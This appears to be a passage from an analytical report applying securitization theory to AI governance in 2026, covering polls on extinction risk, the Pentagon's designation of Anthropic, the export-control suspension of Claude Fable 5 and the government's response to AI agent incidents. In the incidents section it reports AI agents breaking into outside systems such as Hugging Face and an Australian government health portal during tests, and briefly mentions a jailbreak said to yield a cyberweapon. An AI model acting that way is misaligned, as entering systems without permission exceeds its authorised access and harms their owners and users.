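The breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) is less dramatic than the 63 per cent total. Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk, and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. The total combines all three groups. Without the "moderate" group, it falls to 37 per cent, which is still remarkable. The question attached no numbers to these words, so a person who sees a moderate risk of extinction may mean almost anything from one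 chance in a thousand to one in three.

Public First found much the same in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax reports that Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Depending on the country, between 55 and 65 per cent chose one of the same three answers, and between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or nonexistent. On average, 12 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were more likely than most to give that answer.

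Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Concern is weaker than belief, since people can sensibly worry about things they think unlikely, such as house fires. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. In a CBS News poll reported the same month in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

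These surveys followed weeks of alarming news, including public warnings from Anthropic employees, so some of the fear may fade. General attitudes had changed little, though, which suggests that many people were already uneasy before the news. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose slightly, from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September.

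### Whether people would accept exceptional measures

People can believe in a threat without agreeing that a government may break its usual rules to stop it. Pollsters asked several questions about what should be done, but they mostly offered ordinary measures. The Reuters/Ipsos figures below come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Poll of US adults | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
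|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 people | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 people | Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
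| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | One of four options for the pace of development | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |

Independent safety standards are ordinary regulation. A pause would be more drastic, but Congress could order one by statute, and companies could agree to one without government involvement. None of the questions in the table specifies who would impose the pause or what would happen to a company that refused. In the Public First question, as Irtafax and Digi24 describe it, choosing the pause also meant agreeing that AI was already good enough, so someone content with today's chatbots could choose that answer without being afraid.

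Sanders told the Senate that 81 per cent of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI. He did not name the pollster in the passage that The New Republic quotes, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if it is right, it is poor evidence that people want exceptional politics, because regulating is a legislature's normal job. Most Reuters/Ipsos respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, which is also normal work for a government.

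A pollster who wanted to measure consent would have to describe a specific break with the rules. She might ask whether the president should be able to shut down a data centre without a law or a court order, whether a secret government programme should take over the leading laboratories, or whether officials should be allowed to search private computers for dangerous models. She would also need to ask for how long, because people who would accept such powers for a month might not accept them for ten years. None of these September questions measures how many people would accept them at all.

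Public consent may also depend on which danger people have in mind. Among Trump's voters, 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent favoured continued development, but almost half said in answer to another question that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some voters may have supported both a pause and staying ahead. In several of the six countries, by contrast, majorities told Public First that they could accept falling behind if it made AI development safer and more responsible.

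These results suggest that talk of a race can weaken support for caution among at least some Americans, but they don't prove it, because the two questions offered different choices. Researchers could test this more clearly by randomly assigning people to read about a Chinese lead in AI, about extinction, or about neither, and then asking everyone the same question about an exceptional power. Any large difference between the groups would be due to the framing.

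Even a good poll would measure only part of what the theory means by acceptance. In Paul Roe's distinction between moral and formal support, voters can give a measure moral support, but a legislature, a court or a government department usually has to give it formal support. In September 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted more caution, but the president wanted speed, and The Straits Times reported that the House of Representatives would be in recess until November. A president who wanted exceptional powers over AI could cite the public's fear as a kind of permission, although these polls asked only about safety standards and the pace of development.

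## Which government measures on AI had left ordinary politics by mid-2026

Government actions determine whether exceptional politics has begun. Official texts and polls can show only how people talk about AI and how much they fear it. Most of the measures worth examining up to the end of June 2026 are American, and none of the American measures discussed below relied on a declared emergency.

Officials cited an existing law or power for nearly all of the government measures on AI. Floyd's legal test counts anything possible under non-emergency law as unexceptional, so it would classify these measures as ordinary politics almost automatically. Two more useful tests are whether officials skipped a step that normally protects the people affected, such as public notice or a chance to reply, and whether a court found that they had exceeded their powers.

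| Measure | Legal basis | Stated threat | What was secret | Who could review it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Weapons development and military use abroad, above all in China | Letters to individual exporters | Other departments (for licences), Congress and courts | Ordinary, with a private shortcut |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | The president's existing authority and existing funds | Losing a race for technological dominance | Classified data and research | Congress, through the budget | Ordinary |
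| Designation of Anthropic, February–March 2026 | Two procurement statutes | A supplier that might restrict software the military relies on | The formal determination, for about two weeks | Federal courts | Exceptional in part, and still in court |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | The president's authority over federal agencies | Cyberattacks that use advanced AI | The process for testing models | Officials only, under the order itself | No rule broken |
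| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Export control law | Misuse of a model whose safeguards had a gap | The letter and the evidence | Courts and Congress, afterwards | Exceptional |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Ordinary EU legislation | Harm to health, safety and basic rights | Companies' trade secrets | Parliament and courts | Ordinary |

### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips under a statute that Congress passed in the usual way, and the Commerce Department publishes its main regulations. Joe Biden's administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports country by country and also covered model weights. Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls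 Directive”* (2026). This was an ordinary political reversal of a previous government's regulation.

The department can also write privately to a company to say that a particular export now needs a licence, in what is known as an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without the usual rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and answers objections. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and they often precede broader public restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

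These letters bypass public rulemaking, but Congress authorised them, and a typical one concerns an exporter's dealings with particular foreign buyers, so the chip controls are on the whole ordinary politics. The controls also gave officials years of practice with the letters, which are fast and private, before they used them on an AI model in 2026.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump's Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), uses wartime language. It describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, a congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

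The programme itself is much more modest. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform, where researchers can train AI models and automate experiments. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on one of them. It does not put the government in charge of private AI laboratories or set AGI as a goal.

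The order also repeatedly limits officials to what existing law allows and to money that Congress has already appropriated. Some of the work will be secret, since the platform has to follow the rules on classified information and the department has to vet outside users. The order requires an annual progress report to the president but none to Congress, though legislators can ask for one and can refuse to fund the platform. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) compares the programme with Apollo. That comparison fits better than one with the Manhattan Project, which was secret, because Apollo was a public effort and anyone can read the Genesis order.

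### The designation of Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began over a contract. The military had been using Claude in various operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

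After the talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. They took these steps on 27 February and 3 March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

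Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. The first is a military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and that case went before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The second is a 2018 act on supply-chain security, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under this act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after filing its petition.

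The government argues that an army can't rely on software whose maker decides what it may do. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon feared that the company might change the model in ways that stopped it from doing necessary and lawful work. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that, in a democracy, decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument about superintelligence.

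This gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to forbid a contractor from using Claude to write its marketing copy. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used act and sought to stop the use of Claude immediately.

Anthropic argued that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public views on AI safety, and was using a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against an American company that had been open about its terms. It also said that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements to give the company notice and a chance to respond.

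Judge Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second while the case continued. It did agree that a quick decision was needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in early June. In her final ruling in August, Lin called the government's supporting record "slim" and found the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

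On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the statute did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not keep Claude out of the rest of the government.

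Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

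The fourth question is easiest to answer for the designation that Lin struck down. Unless a higher court disagrees with her, the government broke a constitutional rule when it used a security power to punish criticism. The other designation is harder to judge. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority that sided with the government treated the procedural failings as harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If that is a fair summary, even those judges accepted that he had skipped required steps.

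Judicial review remained available, though that had not been certain. The 2018 act bars any federal court from reviewing certain actions when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that Anthropic had several ways to obtain review despite this clause, and both courts later heard the company's arguments in full.

The case is weak evidence that the government had securitized AI itself. Officials spoke of risks to military operations and did not claim that the nation might perish. They described a supplier's limits on AI as the danger and wanted fewer of them. Someone who worries about AI as a threat to humanity would probably have wanted more limits.

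### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign a draft of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed the final version in private on 2 June. A briefing by the consultancy BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls it a scaled-back version of the draft. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

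Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own computers, and federal agencies must strengthen their defences against cyberattack. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws. The part most relevant here covers the most capable AI models.

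The testing process is classified. Several departments must develop benchmarks of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and use them to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify whether they will publish the threshold. The departments may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but need not publish them.

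Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but none of them has a veto. The order gives developers no right of appeal.

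The order formally breaks no rule of ordinary politics, since a president may tell his own agencies to run tests and a company may hand over its software. The danger it describes is also modest. It says that advanced AI makes the nation stronger while introducing "new national security considerations", which is a much weaker claim than calling AI a threat to the nation's survival.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

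Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the kind of licence requirement that the June order had not authorised. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected users. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

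The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Sacks said publicly that it could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen only a narrow technique, which mostly involved asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws in it. It also says that these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the letter gave no technical details and the government published no evidence.

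The letter was of the "is informed" type, which Commerce had also used for chips. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

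Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* then identified several weak points in the order's legal basis. Commerce had cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce did not explain in its letter what military intelligence use it had in mind. It also treated giving someone access to a model as "releasing" its technology, but a person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code, and the bureau had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic itself has often complained about.

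Congress had been addressing the same gap through ordinary legislation. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought existing law did not cover such use. If they were right, the department gave itself a power that Congress had not yet granted.

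Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. The suspension was short, but it left one company with continuing duties that no legislature had debated. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

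The suspension is the best example of an exceptional measure in this period. Officials bypassed public rulemaking, gave no public reasons and, as Kessler later confirmed, sought no review from other departments. They had also skipped some of these steps with the earlier letters about chips, but those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas the suspension made a product unavailable worldwide. A company filed a lawsuit on 23 June arguing that the department also broke the law, but that question is unsettled.

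The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, waiting a few weeks for public comment would have been absurd. But urgency doesn't explain why the department withheld its reasons once the model was offline. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and asked for a process set out in a statute.

### What the EU AI Act does differently

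The European Union passed its AI Act through ordinary politics. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the Parliament and the member governments approved it in 2024 after long public argument. It applies to many uses of AI, from hiring to medical devices, and puts extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

The Act and the June order differ most in how they determine which models are covered. The Act sets a public threshold for systemic risk of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose a systemic risk. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, using secret tests.

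The Act also addresses the Fable problem. Powers due to take effect in August 2026 allow the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine one that refuses. A company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This process may well be slower than Lutnick's letter. A count of arithmetic operations is also a crude measure of danger, since a small model can be good at hacking, but the measure is public, so people can criticize it.

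Ordinary legislation can leave room for exceptional measures. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would do little to restrain a European government in a dispute with a supplier over autonomous weapons. The limits would have to come from that country's constitution and procurement law.

### When evaluation is classified but voluntary

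The June order is the hardest of these measures to classify because it reduces public scrutiny even when every official follows the rules. If the NSA tests a model and raises no objection, the public won't know how dangerous the model was or what standard it met. The public also may not find out if a company declines to take part. Suing would be difficult, because nobody has compelled the company to do anything and the order creates no enforceable rights.

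Some of this secrecy is sensible. A published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Governments also keep some ordinary regulation confidential. Bank supervisors, for example, don't publish everything they learn about a bank's weaknesses, because doing so could start a run. But legislatures created bank supervision by statute and defined supervisors' powers and duties, whereas the president issued the June order alone.

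Under the speech-act version of securitization theory, the order shows little sign of securitization, because nobody claimed that survival was at stake, demanded an exceptional measure or broke a rule. Bigo and Huysmans's practice-based version would treat it as a typical case, because an intelligence agency acquires a new task, its experts write the tests, and companies get used to visiting it before a launch. Wæver's doubt that such routines count as security is unconvincing when the routine is a classified test run by the NSA.

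Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka draw attention to officials' expertise, which matters here because the tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that is bad at hacking but gives dangerous medical advice would pass. Over time, officials and companies could come to regard a model as safe if it has satisfied the NSA, even though nobody publicly decided that hacking was the most important danger.

The practice-based approach can show that security agencies are gaining influence, but not when that influence becomes exceptional. The fourth question is still the better guide to that, and the answer depends on whether companies can really refuse. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". In July, Kessler told legislators that companies now knew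 his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

That remark casts doubt on whether participation is voluntary. It doesn't prove that the government suspended Fable to punish Anthropic for not participating, since the order's framework did not exist yet and Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing Fable for weeks before the launch. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will think carefully before declining a test. If Commerce ever sent a similar letter to a company because it had refused a test, the evaluation would become a compulsory licence that Congress never authorized.

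Congress could make such a change easier to detect without publishing the tests. It could require the NSA to show the threshold to the intelligence committees and to report each year how many companies took part, how many declined, and whether Commerce later sent a letter to any that declined.

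## How governments responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no AI incident had yet frightened the general public. Several did in the following months, so the rest of the year is a useful test of securitization theory. The Copenhagen School calls such shocks facilitating conditions, which should make people readier to accept exceptional measures. Aschenbrenner, who had Covid-19 in mind, predicted that Washington would respond to AI late and then dramatically.

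### The breaches and the companies' pauses

During tests in 2026, some AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered outside computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal.

Companies often disclosed the incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Politicians therefore faced a series of admissions over several months, which is harder to rally a country around than a single attack.

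The companies acted before any government did. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies paused the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. Sam Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety. Anthropic later moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a security incident had caused the delay. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend.

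These were private decisions, which the companies could reverse on their own. David Sacks thought this was right, and wrote that a company frightened by its own models should slow down and stop asking for anyone's permission. He also accused the companies of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they could "form a cartel". If he described their wishes fairly, this was one of the few requests that autumn for an exception to existing rules, though Congress could grant it by statute.

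### The president as guardrail

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Trump replied two days later in posts quoted by the Los Angeles Times. He called an AI takeover a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. He claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and said his administration had stopped Amodei and others from doing bad things. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

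The president presented himself as a guard against AI while denying that it posed a threat, partly because the danger he did accept was China winning the race. He treated Americans who wanted to slow down as China's helpers, and later extended this hostility to people's choice of words. An executive order of 29 September required the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence", and in October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

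The president's existing powers also help explain why he did not declare an emergency. The Fable suspension had shown that officials could take a product off the market with a letter. A president with such powers gains little from a declaration, which would invite Congress and the courts to examine his reasons. In Schmitt's theory, the sovereign decides whether there is an emergency, so a president who announces that there is none is also using that authority.

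In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026), a former CIA officer, offers a more sinister interpretation. He argues that Trump presents himself as the one person entitled to deal with a higher intelligence on everyone else's behalf, like a priest between God and a congregation. Cash's argument relies on the phrase "superior intelligence", but Trump's order and most reports use "super intelligence", which doesn't so clearly rank machines above people. Cash's claim that the president sees other institutions as inadequate is better founded, since it rests on the guardrail post itself. However, the post was a boast rather than a measure, and it gave Trump no new power.

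Meanwhile, Congress was working on ordinary legislation. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was negotiating with Democrats on a bill to address AI's most catastrophic risks, including its use to develop biological weapons. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed placing government auditors inside AI laboratories and creating a federal "kill switch" to shut down agents in an emergency. The switch would be an emergency power that legislators had debated and defined in advance. It was far from clear that Mike Johnson, the speaker, would allow a vote. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

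### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration's first formal response was a voluntary accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), told reporters that the companies understood they had "to self-police". Such an accord is the opposite of an exceptional measure, because the government gains no power and the companies can leave.

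Five days later Trump named the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief, and the director of the government's personnel office. Trump had promised an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Congress created the Space Force by law, whereas the new force is a committee that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Trahan objected that the new force lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorization. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise.

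Officials who described the charter of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" to the Wall Street Journal said that risk would still be managed mainly through industry. The charter keeps the force within existing authorities and allows its term to be extended or its functions to be transferred to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation among the subjects of the force's report.

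The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. Its report is due 120 days after that, around 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders also warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "inadequate corrective action". They did not specify a penalty.

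Clayton sounded more like a regulator over the weeks. On 17 October he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company was responsible if its product hacked a website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he was considering a legal duty for developers to report incidents. His example was a test in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He said "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. A reporting duty would be ordinary regulation if Congress enacted it or an agency adopted it after public comment. Clayton's instruction as head of national intelligence is harder to classify, because he did not name a law that would require a company to obey it.

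In November the force discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December. Congress could reduce the danger through the routine step of renewing it.

The Justice Department set up its own task force. A memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November puts senior officials in charge of coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges. This changes who decides when the department uses its existing power to prosecute. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says that the task force's aims include protecting American leadership from foreign misuse and advising on laws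 that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

The most recent step was a meeting on 3 December between the Super Intelligence Force and the six signatories of the accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but they do not make the promises enforceable.

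### An emergency that officials declined to declare

In mid-November the government had a much better reason to use emergency language. A Microsoft failure shut down email for many companies. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for four and a half hours, the longest halt to American air travel since 11 September 2001. Problems at JPMorgan Chase and Apple followed, and then the NSA's internal network failed.

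US officials tried to reassure the public in 2026, whereas the government had securitized terrorism after the attacks of 2001. Trump said "It's fine", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the failures were unrelated and that the country was "not under systemic attack". *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Clayton blamed the NSA outage on a software patch for a flaw that someone had discovered with AI. But Republican senator Josh Hawley, usually a Trump ally, said that if it was all a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world".

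Specialists were uneasy but mostly did not allege an attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin called a common culprit very unlikely, though he could not rule one out. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI was finding software flaws so quickly that having to patch many systems at once was straining organisations. In that case, AI would be a cause of the trouble without any agent having escaped.

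The episode fits poorly with Wæver's early view that power holders will always be tempted to securitize. The government could have used the grounded aircraft, failing banks and an intelligence agency's broken network as a pretext for doing so. Its officials may have held back because they believed the technical explanation. They also had a political reason, since admitting that AI was endangering the country would have strengthened the case for regulating it.

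In a similar case at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers formed an emergency review group. At the 3 December meeting, the companies joined officials in repeating the government's assessment that such discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

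### The midterms and the proposals of 30 November

The elections of 3 November changed the audience, giving Democrats at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about nearby construction from those who feared human extinction.

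The victorious Democrats then argued about committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. In November, some incoming chairs lobbied against the idea because it would reduce their committees' jurisdiction. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. The time legislators spent on jurisdiction suggests that they did not believe the nation's survival was at risk.

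On 30 November the two leading companies tried again. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments for training models and using them inside a company, as well as for releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, and evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to employees'. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards, the government could block its training or release. Amodei no longer thought promises were enough, because a single company that broke its promises could endanger the public.

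Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo the same day. They wanted shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and a requirement that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control".

Amodei's language is alarming, but he proposed a statute as the remedy. Whether the power to block training that he proposed stayed within ordinary politics would depend, as with any shutdown power, on limits set by Congress and a right of appeal. He also wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they complied, neither of which suggests an attempt to escape normal law.

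Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but small developers could not. The objection is reasonable for audits of small custom models, but weaker for the waiting period and the power to block training, which would mainly affect frontier companies. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the Democratic victories had still made safety legislation more likely.

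### Sanders's national emergency

Two days later, Bernie Sanders said on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency. His statement had no legal force under the National Emergencies Act, and no vote followed.

Sanders built much of the speech on recent events. Hindustan Times reports that he cited the November outages and called the Australian breach the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. The Australian case supports his claim that companies can lose control of their agents, but the outages support it much less if officials were right about the patches.

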